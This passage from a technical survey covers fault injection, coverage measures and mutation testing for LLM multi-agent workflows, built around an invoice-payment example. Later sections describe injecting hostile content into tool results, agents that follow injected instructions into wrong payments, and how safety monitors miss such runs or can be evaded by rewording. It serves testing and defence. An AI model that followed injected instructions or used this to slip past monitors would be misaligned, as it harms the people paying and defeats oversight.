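A fault set for index 4 would alter the summary in run A and the invoice file in run B. Averaging the two results would combine two different experiments. An index is safe to use only if the runs are identical up to that point, as they are when restarted from the same saved state.

A tool call is a better marker if the content comes from a tool. "The first call to the address book" matches index 5 in run A and index 6 in run B. The tester can also match on the call's arguments to exclude lookups of other suppliers, but an exact match fails if the agent types the supplier's name differently.

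The most stable way to name a message is by the role its content plays in the workflow. Zhou and colleagues used three roles: a request for action, an observation from a tool or the environment, and a handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. These roles let them compare workflows with different structures. Step 4 is a handoff of evidence in both runs. However, a role can occur several times in one run. In their website administration tasks, observations come back inside a loop, so a rule about "the observation" also has to specify which one.

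*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes llmmas-otel, a tool that supports all three kinds of name. The tool builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each operation leaves a record called a span. One span covers the whole run and contains spans for phases of the work, agents' turns, and individual messages, tool calls and model calls. The labels on these spans include the phase, the agent, the agent's turn number, the sender and receiver of a message, and the name of a tool.

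A fault rule in llmmas-otel pairs a condition on this kind of information with an action. For step 4, the rule could be "when the researcher sends a message to the payer, truncate it". When the rule fires, llmmas-otel records the same type of span as in a clean run and adds labels for the fault, its type and the rule that triggered it. A tester can then compare the clean and faulted traces to see where the fault was injected. The built-in message faults are delay, loss and truncation, so changing €4,800 to €8,400 would require a new action, which the tool allows.

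The developers tested llmmas-otel by adding a one-second delay to 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each task per condition. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay and called the result amplification. In a small two-agent demonstration, the average was 1.05 for a delayed model call and 1.30 for a delayed message. In ChatDev, a larger system of agents that write software together, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, which would mean that a one-second delay added almost a minute.

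They attribute this to a cascade through later steps, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of it. A delay does not change what the agents read, and a few unusually long runs can greatly raise an average. The median amplification for the delayed message in ChatDev was only 6.6.

### Three ways of continuing

The pseudocode starts every faulted run from the beginning and injects the fault when the run reaches the chosen step. The tester can instead restart from a saved state just before that step, or edit a recorded transcript and give it to the model.

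| | Fresh run | Restart from a saved state | Edited transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Task, setup and initial state | Everything the tester saved up to the chosen step | All the text the model reads |
| Can drift | Every step, including those before the fault | Later steps, and anything outside the saved state | The model's next output |
| What the tester can measure | Final outcome | Final outcome | Usually only the next action |
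| Precaution against side effects | Reset the environment before each run | Restore the environment along with the agents | Do not execute the model's next call |

A fresh run comes closest to normal use. The researcher may read other pages or write a longer summary, and the result averages over these differences. However, some of the variation in the outcome arises before the fault and is unrelated to it, so the tester needs more runs to detect a small effect.

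Restarting from a saved state removes this earlier variation and avoids repeating steps 1 to 3. The tester stores the agents' histories, memories and files just before step 4, then runs some continuations with the altered summary and others with the original. Live web pages, the clock and the model's version can still change between continuations unless the tester controls them. Fifty continuations from one saved state show only how the payer handles that particular summary, so the tester should save states from several clean runs.

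A restart is invalid if an earlier continuation changed something that the tester did not restore. Suppose the payer pays the invoice in the first continuation, and the tester then restores the three agents but not the bank account. In the second continuation, the payer finds less money in the account and perhaps a record of the payment, and it may refuse to pay for a reason unrelated to the altered summary. A simulated bank solves this if the tester resets it together with the agents, but nobody can reset a real transfer or a sent email.

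Restarting from the middle of a tool call is especially risky. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) injects a fault in which the outside system carries out a request but the response gets lost. In the invoice example, the payer's transcript would show no confirmation although the money had moved. The benchmark separately records whether the software then resends the same request, continues the existing call, performs the action again, or checks the state of the outside system. Performing the action again could pay the supplier twice. A tester restarting here should first check the bank's records, because the transcript doesn't show whether the payment went through. Woo and colleagues similarly consider retries appropriate only for calls that read data, calls that are harmless to repeat, and calls that the receiving system protects against duplication.

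To test a model on an edited transcript, the tester takes a recorded history, changes one item and asks the model for its next output. This has no side effects as long as nobody executes the call that the model writes next. Researchers also edit successful runs to create examples in which the faulty step is known, and *Aegis* contains 9,533 of these.

Woo and colleagues used this method to study how models respond to failed tool calls. They picked 30 points in six real sessions of a coding agent, inserted three kinds of error at each and varied how the error appeared in the history. Their software always produces the same output from the same input, so any difference in the model's next action had to come from the edit. When they repeated 36 of the conversations as a check, the output was identical. Repeating a run therefore adds no evidence, and the study doesn't show how the models behave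 with the random sampling that most agents use. The agent also often made several calls in one message, so the 30 points came from only 19 messages and were not independent.

The form of an edit can matter as much as its content. In artificial scenarios, Woo and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B an error that no retry could fix, so the right response was to stop and tell the user. The model stopped in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool result. When they deleted the failed call and instead described the error in the user's message, with an explicit instruction to tell the user, it stopped in only 2%. When they kept the failed call and put the same description in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 100%.

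For step 4, the tester should therefore change the total in the researcher's message and leave the rest of the history as the agent's software would build it. The tester can then see whether the payer's next move is to look up the supplier, question the total or ask for help, but not whether a wrong payment follows, because the bank transfer comes two steps later. A sensible compromise is to try many payloads on edited transcripts and then test the most harmful ones in fresh runs.

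## Coverage of the possible injections and its cost

The invoice example has four injection points, and a tester could apply several operators at each, so changing the total in the researcher's summary tests only one of many possible injections. Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests exercised. A coverage figure means little unless the tester names the set, because the same tests can cover all of one set and none of another.

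Suppose the tester uses three operators (missing field, wrong value and false statement) and the company forbids every tool use that an agent's job doesn't require. The invoice example then contains these sets:

| Set | A test covers an item when | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The agent takes part in the run | 3 |
| Tools | Any agent calls the tool | 4: page reader, file reader, address book, bank transfer |
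| Permitted tool uses | A particular agent calls a tool it may use | 4 |
| Forbidden tool uses | A request tempts an agent to use a tool it may not use, and the log records its response | 8, such as the researcher making a bank transfer |
| Handoffs | One agent passes work to another | 2 |
| Steps | The run reaches the step | 6 |
| Pairs of injection point and operator | The faulty content reaches the agent | 12 |

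One successful clean run covers every row except forbidden tool uses and injections. A team could therefore report full coverage of its agents, tools and handoffs without injecting a single fault. Even full coverage of the injections row leaves most payloads untested. For example, changing €4,800 to €8,400 covers "wrong value in the summary", but a payer that flags €8,400 may still pay €4,900.

### Thirteen obligations in a customer-service workflow

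Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, extract the list of things to cover from a workflow's source code. They call each item an obligation. Their main example is an airline customer-service workflow that OpenAI publishes with its toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and passes it either to an agent that answers common questions or to an agent that changes seats. The workflow has 13 obligations:

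- **3 agents:** triage, questions and seats.
- **2 permitted tool uses:** the questions agent looks up an answer, and the seats agent updates a seat.
- **4 handoffs:** triage to each specialist, and each specialist back to triage.
- **4 forbidden tool uses:** triage using either tool, and each specialist using the other's tool.

Forbidden uses soon make up most of the obligations as a workflow grows, because their number depends on the number of agents multiplied by the number of tools. The largest of the study's ten workflows has 12 agents and 12 tools, and 132 of its 167 obligations are forbidden uses. This workflow accounted for almost half of the study's 39,216 seconds of running time.

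To cover an obligation, a language model writes a user request that should trigger it without naming the agent or tool. The software runs the request and checks the log for the expected event. If the event is missing, the software tells the model what happened and the model writes another request, up to five attempts in all. In one workflow, a request for help in Spanish should have led an agent to hand over to a Spanish-speaking agent. The first agent answered three requests itself and handed over only when the fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help. To reduce the number of tests, the software also combines obligations where one implies the other. For example, a test in which the seats agent updates a seat also covers the obligation to reach that agent.

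Across the ten workflows, the tests covered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handoffs. (The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which don't match the paper's totals.) Most misses involved agents two handoffs from the start, or agents whose jobs overlapped. Each test ran under one configuration with GPT-4.1 mini, so another round could give somewhat different counts.

Forbidden uses are harder to count. Kahani and Bagherzadeh rightly require explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked call, because a log without a forbidden call may only mean that the agent had no reason to make one. In their experiment, however, they counted an obligation as covered only when the agent attempted the forbidden call, which happened for 23 of 248 obligations. Under that rule, a workflow whose agents never attempt a forbidden call has zero coverage, however many tests are run.

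The customer-service workflow scored 0 of 4. However, one request meant to make the seats agent look up an answer led the triage agent to attempt the lookup. That use is also on the forbidden list. By the paper's definition, any test can cover any obligation, so the score should arguably be 1 of 4. It would be clearer to count a forbidden use as covered when the request meant to trigger it reaches the right agent, and to report separately whether that agent attempted the use.

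### AgentAssay's five measures

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) measures how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests has explored. The score has five parts, each between 0 and 1.

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called ÷ tools available |
| Path | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls seen ÷ estimated number that exist |
| State | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states seen and λ the number expected |
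| Boundary | Extreme tool inputs tried, such as the smallest and largest payment ÷ all extreme inputs listed |
| Model | Language models tested ÷ models the agent should support |

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows an estimate from ecology called Chao1. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed, on the principle that many species seen only once suggest many more not yet seen. If the tests have found d paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, then

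estimated number of paths = d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose 20 clean runs of the invoice task follow six different paths, with two paths appearing once and one appearing twice. The estimated total is 6 + 4/2 = 8 paths, so path coverage is 6/8, or 75%. If run 21 follows a new path, the estimate rises to 7 + 9/2 = 11.5 and coverage falls to 61%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall this way. The drop is reasonable, since finding a new path late in testing suggests that more remain, but it would give a team that must reach a fixed coverage target a reason to stop testing early.

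The overall score is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five parts multiplied together. With parts of 1, 0.75, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, the score is 0.63. If the tests tried no extreme inputs, the score would be 0, whereas an ordinary average would still be 0.58. A zero draws attention to the gap but hides everything the tests did cover, so the five parts are more useful than the total. The state part depends on the tester's choice of λ, and a tester who finds exactly the expected number of states scores only 63% on it.

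Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of task. Some of the runs were devoted to coverage, but the paper reports no coverage values, so it offers no evidence that tests with higher coverage find more faults. None of the five parts counts injected faults. The path estimate is probably the most useful part for fault injection, because it indicates whether the clean runs have found most of the places where a fault could be injected.

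### FLARE's coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see what breaks. Coverage-guided fuzzing favours variations of inputs that have already led to new behaviour. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to multi-agent systems.

A language model first reads the system's source code and makes two lists of behaviours. The first contains each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: repeated empty replies, pointless loops and straying from the assigned task. The second contains every valid order in which the agents can act. One tested program makes short videos with four agents: a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. It has one valid order if the sequence is fixed, and two if the voice actor and the designer can swap places.

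FLARE then repeats a loop:

1. Pick a starting case at random, giving more weight to cases that have worked well.
2. Change an agent's language model, its temperature (how random its output is) or the initial order of the agents.
3. Run the system and have a language model match the log to the two lists.
4. Raise the weights of the case and the type of change if total coverage grew, and lower them if it did not.

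The loop does not change the user's task, because a different task would need a different definition of success. This is also a reason to inject faults into tool results and messages rather than into the task.

On 16 open-source applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of valid paths, compared with 87.4% for the best of three other fuzzers. It covered 91.4% of the behaviour of individual agents, compared with 90.1%, and both tools reached 100% once Hui and colleagues excluded the three kinds of misbehaviour. FLARE reported 61 failures, of which 5 were crashes. The other fuzzers each reported between 2 and 6 crashes and no other failures.

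The 56 failures other than crashes do not show that coverage guidance works. The other fuzzers could detect only crashes, whereas FLARE had two language model agents that compared each log with a description of correct behaviour. Hui and colleagues did not test FLARE without the guidance. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in FLARE's own analysis, path coverage fell to 90.6% but the number of these failures rose to 67. Better detection seems to have mattered at least as much as better coverage.

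### Scheduled, delivered and adopted faults

A tester can count a fault as covered when the injector schedules it, when it reaches the agent, or when the agent acts on it. Suppose the tester schedules all 12 pairs of injection point and operator in the invoice example. Faults in the supplier's page never reach the researcher because it doesn't open the page, and the false address book entries reach the payer, but it rejects them all.

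| Injection point | Pairs scheduled | Pairs delivered | Pairs adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Invoice file | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Researcher's summary | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Address book | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Coverage** | **12/12** | **9/12** | **5/12** |

Counting scheduled faults would give the page full coverage, even though the researcher never saw any of the altered pages. Counting adopted faults would treat the address book as untested, even though the payer received all three faults and resisted them. It would also lower coverage whenever the system got better at resisting faults. As in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, coverage should therefore include only delivered faults, and adoption should appear as a separate result.

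A single delivery covers a pair but provides little evidence about the agent, so a coverage report should also give the smallest number of deliveries for any pair. A tester who wants five deliveries needs to plan more than five runs if the agent sometimes skips the step. If the researcher opens the page in 80% of runs, five deliveries take 6.25 runs on average, and if it opens the page in 20%, they take 25. If it never opens the page, the tester can write a task that requires the page or remove the page from the set, as long as the tester discloses this in the report.

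### How many runs full coverage takes

Suppose a tester has T tasks, M models, P injection points and O operators, repeats each injection k times and makes c clean runs per task and model. The total is

runs = T × M × (c + P × O × k)

With 5 clean runs and 5 repeats of each combination of 4 points and 3 operators, the invoice task takes 5 + 4 × 3 × 5 = 65 runs per model. Testing 50 such tasks with 3 models takes 9,750 runs.

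The main experiment of Zhou and colleagues follows the same formula with one more factor, the 3 ways they connected the agents. With 100 tasks, 3 models, 3 repeats and 3 clean runs, it took 18,900 runs to cover 6 of the 15 pairs that their 3 injection points and 5 operators allow. A second comparison added 2 more pairs with another 5,400 runs and reused 10,800 runs from the main experiment.

The price of a run varies widely. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, but most used only a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies charge for). Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. At those prices, 9,750 runs would cost from about $290 to $146,000.

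Testing faults in combination takes far more runs. Four injection points form six pairs, and each point in a pair can have any of three operators, which gives 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. Running each combination five times adds 270 runs per task and model to the original 65. With 20 points instead of 4, there would be 60 single injections and 1,710 combinations of two.

A tester can in principle cover all 54 combinations in nine runs by injecting a fault at all four points in each run and arranging the operators suitably. This works poorly for agents because the tester cannot tell which fault caused a payment to go wrong, and an early fault may end the run before the later ones occur. It makes more sense to choose combinations with a plausible mechanism, such as the false account number and address book outage described earlier.

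Restarting from saved states makes each run shorter. A fresh run of the invoice task takes 6 steps, so testing one injection at each of the four points takes 24 steps. If the tester instead restarts at the moment the altered content arrives, injections at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 leave four, three, two and one steps to run, for a total of 10. This is 58% fewer steps, but the saving in money is probably smaller because later steps usually cost more, since the model has a longer history to read.

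### Ways to economise

A tester can choose injections at random instead of running them all. If 100 of 1,000 possible injections cause harm, a random sample of 30 has a 4% chance of missing all of them. If only one causes harm, the sample has a 97% chance of missing it. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often ordinary faults cause trouble, but it will probably miss a single opening that an attacker would use. Taking some injections from every point helps by ensuring that the sample doesn't leave out a whole point, such as the address book.

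After a change, the tester can run only the tests that touch it. If the company replaces its address book software, for example, the tester can repeat the 15 injections at that point, along with the clean runs, and skip the rest. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, combined a version of this rule with sampling and still needed 29,601 agent runs. They concede that the rule "trades recall for tractability". It can miss failures when a change to one agent affects how another handles a fault. If the company tells the researcher to write shorter summaries, the payer may start to rely more on the address book. A false entry there would then be more dangerous, even though nobody changed the payer or the address book.

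**Stopping when the answer is clear.** The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that checks the evidence after every run, and Bhardwaj adapts it to agents. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the payer handles an injection correctly in at least 90% of runs or in at most 80%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of failing a payer that is right 90% of the time and a 10% chance of passing one that is right 80% of the time. The tester keeps a running total, starting from zero:

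- After a correct run, add ln(0.8/0.9), which is −0.118.
- After a wrong run, add ln(0.2/0.1), which is 0.693.
- Stop and pass the payer at ln(0.10/0.95), which is −2.25, or below.
- Stop and fail the payer at ln(0.90/0.05), which is 2.89, or above.

Twenty correct runs in a row are enough to pass, and five wrong ones are enough to fail. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true rate is either 90% or 80%, and about 80 if it lies near 85%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100. (Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 for the 80% case, but the formula in the paper yields 54.)

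In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which is 78% fewer. However, the agents passed every run, and an unbroken series of successes ends the test almost as quickly as possible. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. Bhardwaj also did not deliberately make any agent worse, so the experiment shows how few runs are needed to pass good agents but not how well the test catches bad ones.

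The same problem affects Bhardwaj's method of getting more information from each run. The method reduces each run to 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was, and looks for differences between two groups of runs. The paper reports a detection rate of 86%, but some of those detections could be false alarms because there was no known change to detect. The "100% saving" in the paper comes from analysing old recordings instead of running the agent. A tester can use recordings of clean runs to find the injection points, but not to see what the payer would do with a false amount, because it never received one in those runs.

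Checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run is not a sound replacement for Wald's test. Each check is another opportunity for a chance streak to look conclusive, so the real error rate rises well above 5%. Stopping at the first successful attack is fine for showing that an attack can work, but the success rate in those runs tends to overstate the true rate.

To search for the worst point first, the tester makes a few runs for each pair of step and injection, then spends the remaining budget on the pairs that look worst. A short first round finds glaring weaknesses but misses many moderate ones. If a false address book entry causes a wrong payment in 40% of runs, five runs have a 92% chance of showing at least one wrong payment. If the rate is 10%, the chance is only 41%.

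It also makes some pairs look worse than they are. Suppose all 12 pairs have the same true rate of 10%. After five runs each, there is a 64% chance that at least one pair shows two or more wrong payments, an observed rate of 40% or higher. The tester should therefore use only new runs to estimate the rate for the worst-looking pair.

Bhardwaj also suggests replacing some runs on an expensive model with runs on a cheaper one that behaves similarly, which could make the first round cheaper still. But Zhan and colleagues found that models differed greatly in which attacks they resisted, so a point that is safe with the cheaper model may not be safe with the expensive one. It would be wise to give every point at least a few runs on the model the company will use.

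### What a small sample can show

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a true success rate well above zero. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with no successes in 20 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 16.1%. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all 20 trials about 12% of the time.

If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence, about 3 ÷ n for large n. The paper's interval uses the Wilson method, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and gives a higher upper limit here except in very small samples.

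| Runs without a success | Highest plausible rate, one-sided | Highest plausible rate, Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 43% |
| 20 | 14% | 16% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Bounding a success rate below 1% takes about 300 runs with no successes, or 381 by the Wilson method. Doing this for all 12 pairs in the invoice example would take 3,600 faulted runs per task and model instead of 60. Few testers will want to pay for that, so it makes sense to reserve this test for injections that an attacker could deliver and that could cost the company real money.

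Small samples also make it hard to confirm that a fault did harm. If all five clean runs end in a correct payment, the difference is significant at the 5% level under a standard test (Fisher's exact test) only if at least four of the five faulted runs end in a wrong payment. Adding clean runs is the most efficient improvement, because all 12 pairs share them. When comparing n treatments with one control, a common rule is to give the control √n times as many runs as each treatment. For 12 pairs and 5 repeats, that means about 17 clean runs instead of 5, which raises the total from 65 runs to 77.

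A passing rate needs a similar margin. Bhardwaj uses three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) and passes an agent only if the whole confidence interval lies above the required rate. If the company requires 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

Pooling the results of many tasks gives larger samples, but five repeats of one task give less information than single runs of five different tasks, because an agent that finds a task easy will probably succeed in all five repeats. When the correlation between repeats is 0.5, five repeats carry about as much information as 1.7 runs on separate tasks. The 250 runs that each model makes for one pair across 50 tasks would then carry about as much information as 83 independent runs. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks, rather than single runs, to calculate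 their confidence intervals. To estimate an average over many kinds of task, a tester should generally spend extra money on new tasks before adding repeats. Repeats are still necessary for measuring how often one particular invoice task goes wrong.

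## Mutation testing of agent workflows and their checks

Unlike the methods described so far, mutation testing injects faults to measure the tests rather than the agent. Suppose the company in the invoice example runs ten test invoices through its workflow after every change, and a developer accidentally gives the researcher access to bank transfers. The agents may still pay all ten invoices correctly, because no test prompts the researcher to move money. A tester can find this gap in advance by making the same mistake on purpose in a copy of the workflow. If every test gives the same result as before, the tests are too weak to catch the mistake, however good the agents are.

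### Fourteen ways to break a workflow

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried this on the ten workflows from their coverage study, which contain 49 agents and 47 tools. They turned each workflow into a graph whose nodes are the agents and tools. An edge between two agents represents a handoff, and an edge between an agent and a tool marks the tool as permitted or forbidden for that agent.

The fourteen operators each make one change to the workflow and fall into four families:

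| Family | Operators | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove, redirect, reverse or add a handoff | The researcher can no longer pass work to the payer |
| Tools | Remove a permitted tool, swap it for another, rename it or make it fail | The address book returns an error |
| Restrictions | Permit a forbidden use, delete a ban without granting permission, or forbid a permitted use | The researcher may make bank transfers |
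| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions or delete an agent's instructions | The payer loses its instructions |

The software sends the same requests to the original and the mutant and compares the runs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three kill criteria, each of which gives a separate score:

- **Changed coordination:** the agents use different tools, make different handoffs or run into different restrictions.
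- **Changed outcome:** the agents complete a task that they previously refused or could not do, or the reverse, or they take their steps in a different order.
- **Forbidden tool call:** an agent succeeds in making a call that the original workflow forbids.

For example, if the address book returns an error, the payer may use the same tools as before but report that it cannot pay. The outcome criterion kills this mutant, but the coordination criterion does not. If the researcher makes a bank transfer, all three criteria kill the mutant.

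Because agents vary from run to run, each request runs three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A request kills the mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs differ from the original's majority behaviour.

None of the three criteria checks whether the result is right. A mutant in which the payer sends €8,400 instead of €4,800 through the usual sequence of calls survives all three. A mutant that does the job equally well through a different sequence is killed. The scores therefore measure whether a set of requests reveals a change to someone comparing the mutant with the original. A company's own tests would also need a rule that recognizes the changed behaviour as a failure.

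### What the smaller test suites missed

The operators produced 1,873 mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh capped the number per operator, which left 1,084 for their 29,601 agent runs. They compared four test suites drawn from the structural obligations in their coverage study, with one request per obligation. The three smaller suites are stand-ins for common testing habits, not tests that real developers wrote.

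| Suite | Requests | Coordination | Outcome | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check | Those for agents within two handoffs of the start | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task success | One to reach each agent and one to make it use a tool | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | A tenth of all requests | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | All requests, including one for each forbidden tool use | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

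Even the best of the smaller suites missed more than a quarter of the coordination faults and 44% of the mutants that allowed a forbidden call. The developer's check caught every mutant that removed a tool an agent needed, because the task then failed. Extra permissions don't make a task fail, so a test reveals them only if an agent happens to use them.

Deleted bans had the lowest scores on the outcome criterion, between 0.19 and 0.28, except that the random suite scored 0.113 on failing tools. It's unclear how much the low scores for deleted bans matter, because the paper describes these mutants inconsistently. It states that deleting a ban without granting permission leaves the tool uncallable, and none of the 126 deleted-ban mutants led to a forbidden call. But it also attributes the low scores to agents only occasionally using the newly allowed tool. If the tool is uncallable, a deleted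 ban does little harm, and the kills presumably come from missing records of blocked calls or from chance. The scores for forbidden calls are better evidence of a real gap.

A company can close much of this gap without running any agents, because comparing permission lists before and after a change would reveal every altered restriction. Runs are necessary for changes that leave the graph intact, such as a failing tool or deleted instructions.

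### Why the full suite scores 1.000

The standard mutation score excludes only equivalent mutants, which no test can kill, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh exclude every mutant that none of their relevant requests killed. The full suite contains all of those requests, so it kills every mutant that remains. In the airline customer-service workflow, for instance, the requests killed three of the four failing-tool mutants on the outcome criterion. Because they excluded the fourth, the full suite scored 3/3 instead of 3/4.

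Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that the score of 1.000 follows from the construction and use it only as a reference point. Across all ten workflows, the full suite killed 983 of the 1,084 mutants on the coordination criterion, or 91%. With all 1,084 mutants as the denominator, the developer's check would score about 0.65 instead of 0.717. Some of the 101 surviving mutants may be equivalent, and others may be faults that a better request would expose. The paper mentions a manual audit of equivalent mutants but gives no results from it.

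Chance differences between runs also affect the scores. If a single run of an unchanged workflow departs from its majority behaviour with probability q, the chance that at least two of three runs do so is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

For q = 0.2, this is about 10%. A mutant that changes nothing would then have a 42% chance of being killed in at least one of five independent tests. Such a kill also distorts the comparison between suites, because the mutant enters the denominator and counts as a kill for the full suite, while any smaller suite without the request that happened to kill it appears to have missed a fault. Running each of the 403 requests three more times on the original workflows would have measured the problem with about 4% of the study's resources, but the paper reports no such check.

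All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which also wrote the requests. The forbidden-call scores depend heavily on this choice, because the same tests would score lower with a better-behaved model. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that the smaller suites would score zero on that criterion with an ideal model that never made a forbidden call unprompted.

### Hostile alterations as mutants

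The same calculation can grade a monitor, which is a program or model that reads an agent's trajectory and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Each mutant is now a run with one hostile alteration, and the monitor kills it by flagging it:

adversarial mutation score = harmful altered runs flagged ÷ all harmful altered runs

Suppose a tester runs the invoice task 100 times, with one hostile alteration in each run, and pairs each of these with a clean run of the same task. All the clean runs end in the correct payment.

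| Runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered content never reached an agent | 10 | 2 |
| Altered content arrived but did no harm | 50 | 15 |
| Altered content led to a wrong payment | 40 | 30 |
| Clean runs | 100 | 20 |

The score is 30/40, or 0.75. This number isn't useful on its own, because a monitor that flagged every run would score 1.00. The tester also needs to report the false alarm rate, which here is 20% of clean runs. If the company processes 10,000 invoices and attackers succeed with 100 of them, the monitor will catch about 75 of the attacks and raise about 1,980 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 27 will be real.

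*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested monitors similarly, but with procedural mistakes instead of an attacker. In a simulated support desk, a fixed script handled refunds correctly. A program then changed one step of a correct run, for example by skipping the customer eligibility check, and replayed the rest. This produced 300 faulty runs of six types, which the monitors judged along with 100 clean runs.

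Mohammadi's main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of faulty runs that a monitor flags minus the share of their clean partners that it flags. The calculation covers the 251 faulty runs whose partners were among the 100 clean runs.

| Monitor | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reading only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
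| Qwen2.5 14B, checking each step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama caught almost every fault because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. False alarms also inflated the catch rate of the monitor that read only the request and reply, though less obviously. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged from the clean run, so this monitor could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs equally often.

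The step-checking monitor raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the alarms from a monitor with that rate would be correct.

Detection also depended on the wording of the payload. One fault type added an invented promise to the reply, using one of four sentences. The step-checking monitor flagged the sentence that apologized and offered a voucher in all 8 cases, but flagged the other three sentences in only 1 of 42 cases. Its average detection rate for this fault type was 18%, but an attacker who knew which sentence it caught would use the others.

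Other researchers have built test sets with hostile content. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, had a language model write 12,536 trajectories, of which 5,536 contain a successful injection. They then trained a simple statistical detector that considers only surface features. It caught 55.4% of the attacks overall, but the rate depended on what the agent did after reading the injected instruction:

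- 88.0% when the agent worked for the attacker for the rest of the run
- 23.1% when it continued with the user's task for a while before taking a hostile step
- 8.2% when it took one or two hostile steps and then returned to the user's task

A tester could therefore move the score a long way just by changing the mix of attacks.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain also included 1,500 harmless trajectories with legitimate content that resembles an attack. A language model they used to check the labels misclassified these. A test of the invoice monitor should include similar cases, such as a genuine notice that the supplier has changed banks, because ordinary clean runs may be too easy to classify.

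*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to mutation testing. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe it as a benchmark of about 1,080 tool-calling trajectories, each made by editing one step of a harmless original. Only two of its twelve risk categories are prompt injections.

Researchers have mutated workflows, tested monitors with paired faults, and edited or invented hostile trajectories. The full adaptation is still a proposal, since none of these studies combines injecting hostile content into live agents at each step, selecting the harmful runs, and comparing the monitor's alarms on those runs with its alarms on paired clean runs.

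### Alterations that change nothing

Some hostile alterations resemble equivalent mutants. A false telephone number on the supplier's page is harmless if nobody calls it, and counting it as a missed attack would understate the monitor's performance. The score above therefore includes only harmful runs.

Harm varies between runs. The payer may reject a false account number in one run and accept it in the next, so one harmless run doesn't prove that the alteration is harmless. A monitor judges one run at a time, so the tester can classify each run by what happened in it. A test suite has to catch the alteration itself, so the tester should repeat the run with the alteration and check whether harm occurs more often than in clean runs.

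The definition of harm should also cover the steps that lead to the final payment. If an instruction on the supplier's page leads the payer to skip the address book, the supplier still gets its money when the account on the invoice is correct, but a fraudster would get it if the invoice were false. In Mohammadi's experiment, 175 of the 300 faults left the outcome correct. In some of these cases, the agent issued refunds without checking eligibility, and the customers were eligible.

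The tester must not use the monitor's own flags to choose which runs to score. In the invoice case, dropping the ten harmful runs that the monitor missed would raise its score from 0.75 to 1.00.

Attacks that the agent resisted need their own row in the results, because teams differ on whether flagging them is correct or a mistake. A security team may want an alarm for every attempt, while a payments team may want one only when money is at risk. Pinjari and Saint-Germain label resisted attacks separately, and their simple detector flagged them nearly twice as often as ordinary harmless runs.

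### Whether mutants predict real faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that catch artificial faults also catch real ones. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared two versions of the developers' test suite that differed only by a test exposing the fault. For 73% of the faults, the version with this test also killed more mutants.

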